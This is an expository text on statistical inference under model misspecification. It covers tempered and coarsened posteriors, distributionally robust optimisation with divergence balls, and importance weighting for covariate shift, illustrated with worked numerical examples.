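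In averages over 30 runs, standard Bayes performed excellently in the first version. In the second, its squared prediction error was about three times the smallest attainable until the sample reached about 100 points. The posterior favoured models with far too many predictors and overstated the accuracy of its predictions. It recovered with more data, but needed much more with 100 candidate predictors than with 50. AIC, BIC and several forms of cross-validation also had severe problems with these data.

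The easy points lie exactly on the true regression function, so one would expect them to help. To see why they don't, consider the expected log loss of a single member of the model, which is

(mean squared error)/(2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²).

The member with the smallest log loss therefore also has the smallest squared error. But a Bayesian prediction averages the densities of many members, and the average can have a shape that no single member has. Here it mixes many regression functions with a small σ. The functions nearly agree at an easy point, where every predictor is zero, so the averaged density there is very narrow. At noisy points they disagree, and the density is wider. The average therefore resembles a model whose noise varies with the inputs.

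A tenfold smaller variance raises the log density at each easy point by 1.15, and these gains outweigh the losses from poor predictions at the noisy points. The averaged predictions can then have a smaller log loss than the best single member. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*. In one run, the averaged predictions' lead over the best member after about 90 points was so large that it would have had a probability of less than one in 10 trillion if the model and the prior had been right.

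The posterior predicted well by log loss, the criterion built into the likelihood, so it would still be usable for someone interested only in log loss, but not for someone who wants the regression function. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose this example to be nasty. The effect was smaller when the easy points were only close to zero, and they leave open how often real data behave like this. The effect can't arise if the model contains every mixture of its members, but a regression model with that property would have to allow noise of almost any shape.

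### Raising the likelihood to a power

The simplest repair is to weaken the likelihood:

π_w(θ | data) ∝ π(θ) × [f_θ(x₁) × … × f_θ(xₙ)]^w.

With w = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and with w = 0 it is the prior. Using a value in between has roughly the same effect as reducing the sample size from n to wn, and people call the result a *tempered* or *power* posterior.

In the example with the variance fixed at 1, the log likelihood is −n(μ − x̄)²/2 plus a constant. Multiplying it by w and assuming a flat prior gives a normal posterior with variance 1/(wn). When the population's variance is 4, the sample average has variance 4/n, so w = 1/4 gives the posterior the right width. The 95 percent interval then extends 1.96 × 2/√n to each side of x̄ and has 95 percent coverage. For any single parameter, the corresponding choice in large samples is w = J/K.

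Raising the likelihood to a single power w can't usually correct the posterior variances of several parameters at once. Suppose we fit a normal model with unknown μ and σ to errors that follow a t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. In large samples the posterior variance for μ is already right, but the variance for σ is a quarter of what it should be. Setting w = 1/4 corrects the interval for σ but makes the interval for μ twice as wide as it should be. Jewson describes methods that avoid this by adjusting the curvature of the log likelihood separately in each direction, so that the posterior covariance matches the whole sandwich matrix.

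Grünwald and van Ommen chose w for a different purpose, which was to predict well. Their method, *SafeBayes*, tries a range of powers and picks the one that minimises

Σ E[−log f_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)],

where the expectation is over the tempered posterior based on the observations before the ith. This is the log loss of someone who predicts each outcome with one randomly drawn member of the model. Ordinary Bayes averages the densities first and takes the logarithm afterwards, and only that order rewards hypercompression. In the simulation with the wrong model, SafeBayes chose powers below 1 and needed about twice as many points as with the right model to reach the same accuracy. Nothing better was to be expected when half the points were uninformative. With the right model it was usually slightly worse than standard Bayes.

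### Replacing the likelihood by a loss

Tempering changes how fast the posterior concentrates but not where, so a misplaced decimal point can still drag it away. Moving the target requires a different loss:

π_ℓ(θ | data) ∝ π(θ) × exp(−w Σ ℓ(xᵢ, θ)).

The ordinary posterior is the case with ℓ = −log f_θ and w = 1. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker justified the general formula in 2016 without assuming that any model is true. Of all distributions q over the parameter, this one minimises

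w × (expected total loss under q) + D(q, π),

so it balances fit to the data against closeness to the prior.

With Huber's loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, the surveyor's five readings give a posterior centred near 100.01 metres, despite the copying error. Losses whose influence returns to zero can also be used, because exp(−ℓ) doesn't have to be a probability density for the data. The density power loss, for example, replaces −log f_θ(x) with −f_θ(x)^β/β plus a term that doesn't depend on x, where β is small and positive. This loss, unlike the logarithm, stays bounded as the density approaches zero.

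Doubling the loss does not move its minimum but halves the posterior variance, and the formula does not determine the right scale. Even when the data are exactly normal with known spread, Huber's loss with k = 1.345 and w = 1 gives a posterior variance about 16 percent too large. So the analyst has to calibrate w here too.

### Conditioning on data close to those observed

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, keep the model and change what the analyst conditions on. They treat the observed data as a slightly corrupted version of ideal data generated by the model. The ordinary posterior conditions on the ideal data being equal to the observed data, while the *coarsened posterior* conditions only on the two samples' distributions being within a divergence R of each other. R is unknown and has an exponential prior with mean 1/α.

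This turns out to be close to a power posterior with

w = 1/(1 + n/α).

The ideal sample scatters around the model's distribution with a variance of order 1/n, and the tolerance adds a variance of order 1/α. The total variance corresponds to a sample of size 1/(1/n + 1/α), which is n times the w above. This effective size never exceeds α, however large n becomes.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether the chance of success in a trial is exactly one half, and believes that small faults could shift the observed share of successes by about 0.02. Near one half, a shift of ε corresponds to a divergence of about 2ε², so α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. The laboratory gives the hypothesis of one half a prior probability of 50 percent and spreads the rest evenly over all other values. If 51 percent of 100,000 trials succeed, the ordinary posterior probability of one half is about one in two million,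 but the coarsened posterior probability is 96 percent. If 56 percent succeed, well beyond the tolerance, the coarsened probability falls to 0.4 percent.

The method is most useful when small misfits would otherwise create spurious structure. Miller and Dunson fitted mixtures of normal distributions to data from two skewed groups. As the sample grew, the ordinary posterior favoured more and more components, because it takes several normal distributions to approximate each skewed one. The coarsened posterior concentrated on two. The same problem arises in flow cytometry, which measures huge numbers of single cells, and *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) uses coarsening to address it.

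The posterior never fully concentrates, which Miller and Dunson call the method's main disadvantage. With α = 1,250, its standard deviation for a chance near one half never falls below about 1.4 percentage points, however many trials are run. This much uncertainty is appropriate if the faults are as large as the laboratory feared, but it wastes data if they are much smaller.

### Choosing the power and what it costs

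With a fixed power such as 1/4, the posterior keeps narrowing around θ* as n grows, at the same rate as the real sampling error. A coarsening power instead shrinks toward zero as n grows, because the analyst wants to learn about the ideal parameter and doubts that θ* equals it. More data cannot remove that doubt, so the analyst has to choose α by judging how large the faults are.

Jewson lists several methods for choosing a fixed power w. One sets w so that the posterior gains as much information from the data as it would be expected to if the model were true. Another matches the posterior to a Bayesian bootstrap, which gives the observations random weights and refits the model each time. Others search for the w that gives intervals their stated coverage in repeated samples. The Bayesian approach of treating w as another parameter and using the likelihood to choose it failed in Grünwald and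 van Ommen's experiments. It tended to select values near 1 because the likelihood did not penalize hypercompression.

Tempered predictions lose some of the internal consistency of probability. For example, if a coin's chance of heads, θ, has a uniform prior, the predicted probability of two heads in a row is the prior average of θ², which is 1/3. Predicting one toss at a time with w = 1/2 gives 1/2 for the first head and, after a tempered update, 0.6 for the second, so the probability of both is 0.3. With w = 1, the probability of the second head is 2/3, and both methods give 1/3.

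If w is fixed, updating in batches gives the same posterior as updating on all the data at once. This fails if w depends on the sample size. With α = 1,250, two batches of 1,250 readings coarsened separately count as 1,250 readings in total, but the same 2,500 readings coarsened together count as 833. Miller and Dunson can reply that both results are proper posteriors given different information, because requiring each batch to be close to its ideal version is different from requiring the whole dataset to be. An analyst would still have to decide which requirement they mean.

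These losses seem acceptable when the alternative is an interval with 67 percent coverage, but they are harder to justify when a better model is easy to write down, as it is in that example.

Recent work has given some of these methods a firmer basis. Jewson reports that Agnoletto and colleagues showed in 2025 that a power posterior for linear regression follows from specifying only the mean and variance of the outcome, rather than its whole distribution. In the same year, Marusic and colleagues developed the theory of posteriors built on M-estimates. Other groups changed the criterion that the posterior minimises so that it scores predictions instead of individual parameter values. Jewson describes the field as new and fast-moving.

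## Decisions that guard against a range of distributions

The methods above change the posterior. A decision-maker can instead keep the posterior, or any other fitted model, and check whether a slightly different model would lead to a different action. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, argue for this approach because the harm caused by a wrong model depends on the decision.

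Their simplest illustration is a normal model fitted to exponential data. For the clinic's waiting times, the normal model gets the mean of one hour right but puts only 2.3 percent of waits above three hours, when the true share is 5 percent. A manager who used this model to plan for waits that long would therefore expect fewer than half as many as actually occur.

Suppose a model gives a 10 percent chance that a flood will destroy a shop's stock this winter. The stock is worth $1 million, and moving it to higher ground costs $150,000. The expected loss from leaving it is $100,000, so under the model the owner should leave it. That choice is wrong only if the true probability of a flood is above 15 percent, so the owner doesn't need to know it exactly.

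An *ambiguity set* contains the distributions against which someone wants to protect a decision. *Distributionally robust optimisation* chooses the action a that solves

min over a of max over Q in the set of E_Q[Lₐ],

where Lₐ is the loss from action a and E_Q is the average under the distribution Q. If the set contains only the fitted model, this is ordinary expected loss. If it contains every distribution, it becomes the minimax rule that Abraham Wald proposed in 1950, and the owner would move the stock however unlikely the flood. Useful sets lie in between.

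Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves "ambiguity". In a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds 100 red and blue balls in an unknown mix. People offered money for drawing red usually prefer the first urn, although without further information red seems equally likely in both.

### The worst case in a Kullback-Leibler ball

One natural ambiguity set contains every distribution Q whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the fitted model P, D(Q, P), is at most a chosen radius C. Although Q can have any shape, finding the worst member reduces to a search over a single number.

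For any λ > 0, let P_λ be the distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(λL) and then rescales the total to 1. This *exponentially tilted* distribution makes costly outcomes more likely. Writing out its divergence from Q gives

D(Q, P_λ) = D(Q, P) − λ E_Q[L] + log E_P[e^(λL)].

The left side is never negative and D(Q, P) is at most C, so

E_Q[L] ≤ (C + log E_P[e^(λL)]) / λ.

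This bound holds for every Q in the ball and every λ. The two sides are equal if Q is the tilted distribution whose divergence from P is exactly C. The worst expected loss is therefore the smallest value of the right side over all λ > 0, and mathematicians call this the *dual* formula. (If the ball is large enough to make the worst outcome certain, the answer is simply the largest possible loss.)

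For the flood at a radius of 0.05, the best λ is 0.85. Tilting multiplies the odds of a flood by e^0.85, or about 2.3, which raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.21. The worst-case expected loss from leaving the stock is then 0.21, so the owner should move it. The advice changes at a radius of about 0.012, where the worst-case probability of a flood is 0.15.

In larger problems the model is often a collection of simulated draws, each with its own loss L, and the analyst only has to weight each draw by e^(λL). *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) uses this method to stress-test decisions based on network models, and notes that the method needs no new derivation for each model. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) applies the same dual formula to systems that learn by trial and reward, where the uncertainty is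 about which state follows each action.

The method needs some limit on large losses. If losses follow a log-normal distribution, for example, E_P[e^(λL)] is infinite for every λ > 0, and the worst-case expected loss is infinite at any radius. This happens because a tiny amount of probability placed far enough out in the tail can raise the expected loss without limit while adding almost nothing to the divergence. Watson and Holmes assume bounded losses and suggest capping them where necessary.

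The method was tried on a fictitious decision about whether a health service should fund a vaccine, using a model with 28 parameters. Not vaccinating had a slightly lower expected loss, but its losses varied more, so vaccination became the better choice in the worst case at a very small radius. This is because, for small λ, the worst-case expected loss rises with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the loss.

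Watson and Holmes also reweighted the draws at random and recorded how often each action had the lower expected loss. Even with quite large perturbations, vaccination did not have the lower expected loss in most of the reweightings. So the advice could easily change if the model's errors could all push in the worst direction, but it was stable if they were as likely to push one way as the other.

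Comparing two actions' worst cases also requires care, because the worst distribution for one action usually differs from the worst for the other. Watson and Holmes therefore also tilt the distribution by the difference between the two actions' losses, which compares both actions under the same distribution.

Watson and Holmes's second example was choosing a schedule for breast cancer screening. The model favoured a first screen at age 59 and another every 15 months, but a very small perturbation made a different schedule best. The schedules had almost the same expected loss, so choosing the wrong one would have made little difference. They call such a problem loss robust but not decision robust. In the flood example, by contrast, the owner's loss could double at a radius of 0.05.

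### Reweighting outcomes or moving them

Other balls give other kinds of protection. Let r be the weight that Q gives an outcome, divided by the weight that P gives it. A *chi-squared ball* limits half the average of (r − 1)² under P to at most C. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst expected loss is then at most

E_P[L] + √(2C × Var_P(L)),

and it equals this value as long as no weight has to become negative. For the flood at C = 0.05 this is 0.195, close to the 0.207 of the Kullback-Leibler ball. If we charge for divergence instead of limiting it, with a price of 1/λ per unit, the worst case becomes E_P[L] + (λ/2) Var_P(L). Protecting against a chi-squared ball is therefore close to adding a penalty on the variance of the loss.

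A simpler set limits how much any single outcome's weight can grow. If no weight can more than double, the worst expected loss is the average loss over the worst half of outcomes. Financial analysts call such an average *conditional value at risk*. For the flood, the average over the worst half is 0.20. The owner would switch to moving the stock when considering only the worst two-thirds of outcomes, where the average loss is 0.10 / (2/3) = 0.15.

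Huber's contamination neighbourhood can also serve as an ambiguity set. Its worst expected loss is (1 − ε) times the expected loss under the model plus ε times the largest possible loss. In the flood example, about 12 percent contamination gives the same worst expected loss as a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.05. When losses have no upper limit, the worst expected loss is infinite for any ε above zero, a problem that *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) sets out to solve.

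Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared balls can only reweight outcomes that have positive probability under P. If P is the sample, and the highest water level in the sample is 3 metres, no distribution in the ball contains a level of 3.1 metres. A *Wasserstein ball* also lets the data points move. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance we must move probability to turn one into the other. With a radius of 0.1 metres, an opponent could raise every reading by 0.1 metres, or a tenth of the readings by 1 metre.

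The effect on a regression is easy to work out. Suppose a line with slope β predicts y from x, the loss is the absolute error, and only the inputs can move. Moving an input by a distance d changes the loss by at most |β|d, so the worst expected loss over a ball of radius ρ is

average loss on the data + ρ|β|.

Guarding a regression against a range of distributions amounts to penalizing steep slopes. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that the lasso and ridge regression, which both shrink coefficients, are distributionally robust in a precise sense.

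The choice between these sets depends on what might change. If the same kinds of cases will occur in different proportions, a reweighting ball is suitable. If instruments will drift or new cases will lie slightly outside the range of the old ones, a Wasserstein ball is better. Sets that fix only the mean and variance are less selective. Blanchet and colleagues point out that such a set still contains distributions that look nothing like the population, however much data we have.

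### Choosing the radius

The answer depends heavily on the radius, and a number like 0.05 is hard to interpret by itself. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought this kind of worst-case analysis from control engineering into macroeconomics, based the radius on how hard the alternatives are to detect.

Suppose n observations really come from P, and we compare P with a nearby distribution Q at divergence C. The log likelihood ratio in favour of Q is then roughly normal with mean −nC and variance 2nC. It is positive, so that the data wrongly favour Q, with a probability p of about Φ(−√(nC/2)). Solving for the radius gives

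C = 2z² / n,

where z is the normal quantile for p, such as 1.645 for 5 percent. Bonhomme and Weidner (2019), in *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification*, use this rule to set the size of a neighbourhood around an economic model. The last column below gives the number of observations at which p is 5 percent.

| Radius | Worst flood probability, Kullback-Leibler ball | Worst flood probability, chi-squared ball | Observations |
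|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.113 | 5,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.145 | 0.142 | 540 |
| 0.05 | 0.207 | 0.195 | 108 |
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.290 | 27 |

The advice to the shop owner changes at a radius of 0.012, which the rule gives for about 440 winters of records. With 50 winters, the radius is 0.11 and the worst-case flood probability is about 0.26, so the owner should move the stock.

This is a sensible way to express doubt about a model fitted to past data. But the radius shrinks as data accumulate, so the rule doesn't protect against later changes. If somebody built a dam upstream last year, even five thousand winters of earlier records would be of little use for predicting floods.

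The choice of p is also a matter of judgment, although it doesn't always matter much. Bonhomme and Weidner simulated 500 people who each faced the same yes-or-no choice in several periods. They wanted to estimate the average effect of one choice on the next, and their reference model wrongly assumed that the differences between people were normally distributed. With five periods, the usual estimate from that model had a bias of −0.067. An estimator that minimises the worst mean squared error over a neighbourhood of the model had a bias of −0.021 with p = 0.01 and −0.005 with p = 10⁻¹⁰. The second neighbourhood is eight times as large, but both mean squared errors were about a quarter of the usual estimate's. The true distribution lay well outside both neighbourhoods. This is encouraging, but the study simulated only one population, and it tested estimates rather than choices between actions.

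Watson and Holmes regard the choice of radius as an open problem. They suggest looking at the weights of the simulated draws and considering radii up to the point where 1 percent of the draws carry 99 percent of the weight. That limit is very generous, because it corresponds to a divergence of at least 4.5, while a radius of 2.3 is enough to make the flood certain.

### Doubt among models and doubt about all of them

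People often have several models, and they can doubt which one is right or doubt that any of them is. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) separate these two doubts in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*. They call models that each have a scientific rationale, such as a policymaker's several climate models, structured models. The unstructured models around them have no rationale of their own and only represent ways the structured ones could be wrong.

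Their criterion looks for the worst distribution of either kind, but charges for its distance from the nearest structured model. With Kullback-Leibler divergence at a price of 1/λ per unit, the identity for tilted distributions gives the worst case as

max over structured models P of (1/λ) log E_P[e^(λL)].

With a single structured model, this is a criterion that Hansen and Sargent proposed earlier. As λ goes to zero, the penalty for distance becomes infinite, and the decision depends only on the worst structured model.

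Suppose one hydrologist's model puts the chance of a flood at 5 percent and another's puts it at 15 percent. Averaging the two chances gives an expected loss of 0.10. An owner who trusts that one of the models is right, but doesn't know which, would plan for 0.15. An owner who doubts both models, with λ = 1, would plan for 0.23.

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive the criterion from axioms about rational preference, but those axioms don't determine λ. Separating the two kinds of doubt is still useful because they call for different work. More data can help choose between the two hydrologists' models, but if both models leave out the same tributary, someone has to build a third.

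### The price of caution

The stock owner who pays 0.15 to avoid an expected loss of 0.10 spends 50 percent more than necessary if the original model was right. The usual criticism of worst-case methods is that they justify such spending too readily, because they assume an opponent who knows the decision and picks the most damaging distribution.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, describe the trade-off for Wasserstein balls. They bound the extra loss in a new environment by a sum of three terms. The first is proportional to the distance from the new distribution to the nearest member of the ball, so it falls as the radius grows and reaches zero once the ball contains the new distribution. The second is the loss due to caution, which rises with the radius. The third doesn't depend on the radius. Ordinary training has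 no loss due to caution, but its first term is proportional to the full distance between the old and new distributions.

Most earlier guarantees held only if the radius shrank to zero as the sample grew. Li and colleagues observe that the method then protects against overfitting but not against a real change in the population. Some of those guarantees also needed impractical amounts of data. In ten dimensions, the standard radius for a Wasserstein ball shrinks like n^(−1/10), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many observations.

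When nobody can name a plausible size for the change, *robust satisficing* is an alternative. The decision maker sets an acceptable expected loss τ for the distribution seen so far, and then looks for the action with the smallest k such that

expected loss under Q ≤ τ + k × (distance of Q from the data)

for every Q. This replaces a question about how far the world might move with one about how much loss is tolerable today, which a manager may find easier to answer.

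Li and colleagues find that distributionally robust optimisation does better when people know the size of the change but not its direction, but that satisficing can do better when they know the direction and badly underestimate the size. In their simulated supply network, planners knew that demand would rise. Satisficing had lower total costs when ordering early was cheap and the planners had greatly underestimated the rise. Its advantage narrowed as early ordering became more expensive and disappeared when they overestimated the rise.

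### More weight or less for extreme points

Robust statistics and distributionally robust optimisation both prepare for an opponent, but robust statistics limits the influence of extreme data, while distributionally robust optimisation increases it. Suppose we apply a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.05 to the surveyor's five readings, with squared error as the loss. The opponent raises the weight of the bad reading, 110.02, from 0.20 to about 0.34. The best estimate against this opponent is 103.35 metres, compared with 102.00 for the ordinary average and 100.01 for Huber's estimator. With an unlimited radius, the best estimate would be the midpoint between the lowest and highest readings, about 105 metres.

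Blanchet and colleagues distinguish robust statistics from distributionally robust optimisation by when the problem arises. In robust statistics, something corrupts the data before the statistician sees them, and the statistician can try to correct for this to learn about the clean population. In distributionally robust optimisation, the data are sound but the population changes after the decision, so the statistician can only prepare for the change.

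Huber's game and distributionally robust optimisation both guard against the worst distribution, but they belong in separate groups because the opponent controls different things. Huber's opponent can corrupt only the data, and the statistician is still judged on the error in estimating the centre of the uncontaminated distribution. In distributionally robust optimisation, the opponent chooses the distribution on which the decision will be evaluated.

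To undo the damage, we solve an optimistic problem, in which we choose the distribution in the ball that gives the smallest loss, rather than the worst one, along with the estimate that fits it. The tilting uses e^(−λL), so points with large losses lose weight. For the surveyor's readings, a radius of 0.05 cuts the weight of the 110.02 reading to about 0.085 and gives an estimate of 100.85 metres. At a radius of 0.22, the bad reading has practically no weight, and the estimate is 99.995, the average of the other four. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that this optimistic version reproduces many estimators from robust statistics.

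The right treatment depends on whether the extreme points will recur when the result is used. The surveyor's copying error won't, so it should count for less. Suppose instead that the five numbers are the beds a hospital needed on five days, roughly 100 on four of them and 110 on the fifth. If the busy day was real and such days may become more common next winter, it makes sense to plan for more than the average.

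Many data sets contain both errors and rare but genuine cases. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patient records have the wrong diagnosis and another 20 come from people with an unusual form of the disease. A model may have large losses on all 40. Worst-case training would put heavy weight on fitting the wrong diagnoses, while a rule that drops the 20 records with the largest losses might drop the unusual patients.

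Recent methods try to handle corrupted training data and later shifts in the population together. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) models an opponent who corrupts the training data, followed by a shift in the population before the model is used. Under standard assumptions, its approach reduces to a convex problem, a kind that computers solve reliably, but the data provide only inexact information about it. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) treats a similar problem for models of patient survival time. It combines Huber's contamination model for the training data with a change in the mix of patient groups when the model is used.

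Such methods still require the analyst to assume how much of the data is bad and how the population may shift. The losses alone can't show which of the 40 patient records are wrong, so someone who knows the disease should check them.

### When the protection changes nothing

A different criticism applies to classifiers, which assign each case to a category. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that guarding against the distributions in a reweighting ball, including the Kullback-Leibler ball, often produces the same classifier as ordinary training.

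If we score a classifier by its error rate, each case has a loss of 0 or 1, and the worst error rate in the ball depends only on the ordinary one. At a radius of 0.05, a classifier with 10 percent errors has a worst case of 21 percent, and one with 12 percent errors has a worst case of 23 percent. A lower ordinary error rate means a lower worst case, unless the ball is so large that the worst case is 100 percent. Minimising the worst error rate therefore selects the same classifier as ordinary training.

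In practice engineers train classifiers with a smoother loss, such as the log loss, but Hu and colleagues show that worst-case training still leads to the ordinary best classifier if the model can represent any function and the data are unlimited. Suppose that 70 percent of the cases with a certain input are "yes". A classifier that leans towards "yes" has larger losses on the "no" cases, so the opponent gives those more weight, but never so much that "no" becomes the better answer, because the classifier would then switch to "no" and the opponent would raise the weight of the "yes" cases instead.

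For limited models, including neural networks with a single output, any solution that worst-case training converges to is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. Hu and colleagues conclude that this does more harm than good in classification, because it makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers without making its error rate robust to a shift. The conclusion doesn't carry over to regression, where people use the same loss in training and testing. The steeper loss can then protect against a shift, though it remains very sensitive to bad data.

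Hu and colleagues propose narrowing the ambiguity set by imposing some structure on the possible shifts. Suppose that 90 percent of cases belong to a large group and 10 percent to a small one. Classifier A errs on 10 percent of cases in both groups. Classifier B errs on 5 percent in the large group and 40 percent in the small one, or 8.5 percent overall. B has the lower worst-case error over a Kullback-Leibler ball of any radius too small to make every case an error, because the opponent can reweight A's mistakes just as easily as B's. But if only the sizes of the groups can change, and they could become equal, B's error rate could rise to 22.5 percent while A's would stay at 10 percent.

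## Why a change of distribution hurts a misspecified model

Worst-case training prepares a model for changes like the one that would hurt classifier B, when people don't know which change will come. Often they know more, for example because they have already seen the new inputs. They can then correct for the change directly, but the need to do so depends on whether the model is misspecified.

### Inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

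A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of a system's training data and that of the data it is used on. In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and output doesn't. Suppose an ice-cream seller models how daily sales depend on temperature using spring data, then uses the model in July. The days are hotter, but the seller still sells as much ice cream on a 20-degree day as in April.

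In a *label shift*, some outcomes become more common, but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. Suppose 90 percent of patients with flu have a fever, and 10 percent of other patients do. If 5 percent of patients have flu, a patient with a fever has a 32 percent chance of having it. In an epidemic, when 30 percent have flu, that chance is 79 percent. A doctor who knows both flu rates can correct the old answer without new patient records by multiplying the patient's odds of flu by 8.1, the factor by which the overall odds of flu have risen.

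The relation between input and output can also change. After a railway station opens nearby, a house of a given size sells for more than it used to. Predictions based on the old sales will be too low, and correcting them requires data from new sales.

These cases are hard to tell apart without new outcomes. The seller can see from a weather forecast that July is hotter, but only July's sales can show whether people still buy the same amount at 20 degrees. The classification also depends on what the seller recorded. If all the spring data came from weekdays and the July stall opens at weekends, the relation between temperature and sales will seem to have changed. If the model also used the day of the week as an input, the same change would be a covariate shift. Li and colleagues note that reliable learning is generally impossible when the shift could be anything and nobody has information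 about it, so every correction must assume something about what stayed the same.

### Shimodaira's result

The basic theory of covariate shift comes from the Japanese statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that in large samples a correctly specified model needs no correction at all. A misspecified model should be refitted with each old observation weighted by

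w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p is the density of the old inputs and q is the density of the new ones.

The weights work because of a simple identity. If L(x) is the expected loss at input x, its average over the new inputs is

∫ L(x) q(x) dx = ∫ [q(x)/p(x)] L(x) p(x) dx,

which is the weighted average over the old inputs. Minimising the weighted loss on old data therefore approaches the best fit for the new inputs.

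Tian (2024) explains in *Lecture 3* why a correct model can do without the weights. At any single input, no other parameter value has a smaller expected log loss than the true one, because the difference is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which can't be negative. A value that is best at every input is also best on average, however the inputs are distributed. A misspecified model has no such value, so it must accept errors at some inputs, and the distribution of the inputs determines where errors add least to the average loss.

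The straight lines fitted earlier to y = x² show how much this can matter. Suppose we want to predict y for inputs spread evenly over (1, 2). The best line there, y = 3x − 13/6, has a mean squared error of 1/180.

| Inputs used for fitting | Line | Mean squared error on (1, 2) | Multiple of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3x − 13/6 | 1/180 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2x − 2/3 | 16/180 | 16 |
| (0, 2), weighted | 3x − 13/6 | 1/180 | 1 |
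| (0, 1) | x − 1/6 | 241/180 | 241 |

Under the new distribution, the line fitted on (0, 2) has 16 times the error of the best line. The new density is 1 on (1, 2) and the old density is 1/2 on (0, 2), so the weight, which is the ratio of new to old, is 2 for inputs above 1 and 0 for inputs below it. Weighting removes all the excess error but ignores half the data.

The line fitted on (0, 1) is much worse. At x = 2 it predicts 1.83, while the right answer is 4. Weighting can't help, because the new density is zero at every old input, so every observation gets a weight of zero.

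Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem in either case. If we test the line fitted on (0, 1) on held-out data from that interval, its mean squared error is 1/180, as low as any line can achieve on an interval of this length. The line fitted on (0, 2) has a mean squared error of 16/180 on both (0, 2) and (0, 1), so someone monitoring its errors would see no increase after the shift and would have no reason to suspect that a line with one-sixteenth of the error was available.

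### What the weights cost

With noisy readings, throwing away half the data has a price. Suppose each reading has a random error with standard deviation 1 and there are n readings on (0, 2). On the new inputs, the unweighted line's mean squared error exceeds that of the best line by about

1/12 + 2/n.

The first term comes from fitting the wrong interval, and the second from the noise. For the weighted line the excess is about 4/n. The two excesses are equal at 24 readings, so with fewer readings the unweighted line is better on average, even though the model is wrong and the weights are exactly right.

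Shimodaira found that for moderate sample sizes the best weights lie between these two extremes, and proposed choosing them with a variant of Akaike's criterion. In this example, with 24 readings, both lines have an excess of about 0.17. Giving the readings below 1 a tenth of the weight of the others reduces the excess to about 0.13.

Weighted readings carry much less information as the shift grows. As a rule of thumb, n weighted readings carry about as much information as n divided by the average squared weight (for weights that average 1) unweighted ones. In the example the average squared weight is 2, which gives n/2. If the old inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the new ones follow the same distribution shifted by m standard deviations, the average squared weight is exp(m²), which is 2.7 for m = 1, 55 for m = 2 and about 8,100 for m = 3. Small shifts in many inputs add up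 in the same way. If 100 independent inputs each move by 0.3 standard deviations, too little to notice in any one of them, the average squared weight is again about 8,100, and ten thousand weighted readings carry little more information than one unweighted reading.

A correct model handles the same shift easily. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that plain maximum likelihood has an excess loss of order

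Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

where I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the old and new inputs, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The inverse of I_S describes how uncertain the parameters are after fitting on the old inputs, and I_T how much an error in each parameter matters at the new ones. For a linear regression on standard normal inputs whose means then shift, the trace is the number of inputs plus the total squared shift. With 100 inputs that each move by 0.3, it rises only from 100 to 109.

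Ge and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, so weighting a correct model only adds variance. Shimodaira had shown that plain maximum likelihood was the best of the weighted estimators in large samples. The new result covers all estimators and finite samples, and unlike the theory for the weighted estimator, it doesn't require a bounded density ratio. For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues proved only that plain maximum likelihood sometimes converges to the wrong fit while the weighted version converges to the right one, and that in at least one setting no method improves on weighting by more than a constant factor.

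A correct model needs no correction for a change of distribution, but its estimates can still be poor. Suppose we fit a quadratic, which is the correct model for the parabola, to noisy readings on (0, 1) and use it on (1, 2). For new inputs on (0, 1), the trace would be 3, the number of coefficients. On (1, 2) it is 255, so we need 85 times as many readings for the same accuracy. With 100 readings, the quadratic's mean squared error as an estimate of the true curve is about 2.6, while the false straight line's is about 1.5. They tie at 180 readings, as Hjort's tolerance radius predicts, so the line's failure on (1, 2) is a reason to prefer the quadratic only if we have more than 180 readings.

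### Gentler weights

People rarely know the density ratio and have to estimate it from a sample of new inputs, which adds another source of error. To lower the variance, they often replace q/p with q/(p + λq), which never exceeds 1/λ, but this introduces some bias.

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *TILT*, obtain a similar effect without estimating any ratio. They fit the sum of two functions, f + b, to the old data, penalise b² at the new inputs, and then keep only f. If f misses the true average by h at some input, the contribution of that input to the objective is

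p(h + b)² + λqb².

The best choice of b is −ph/(p + λq), which leaves λq × h² × p/(p + λq). If an input occurs only in the old data, b can cancel the whole error without penalty, but the penalty prevents this at inputs that are common in the new data, so f itself has to be accurate there.

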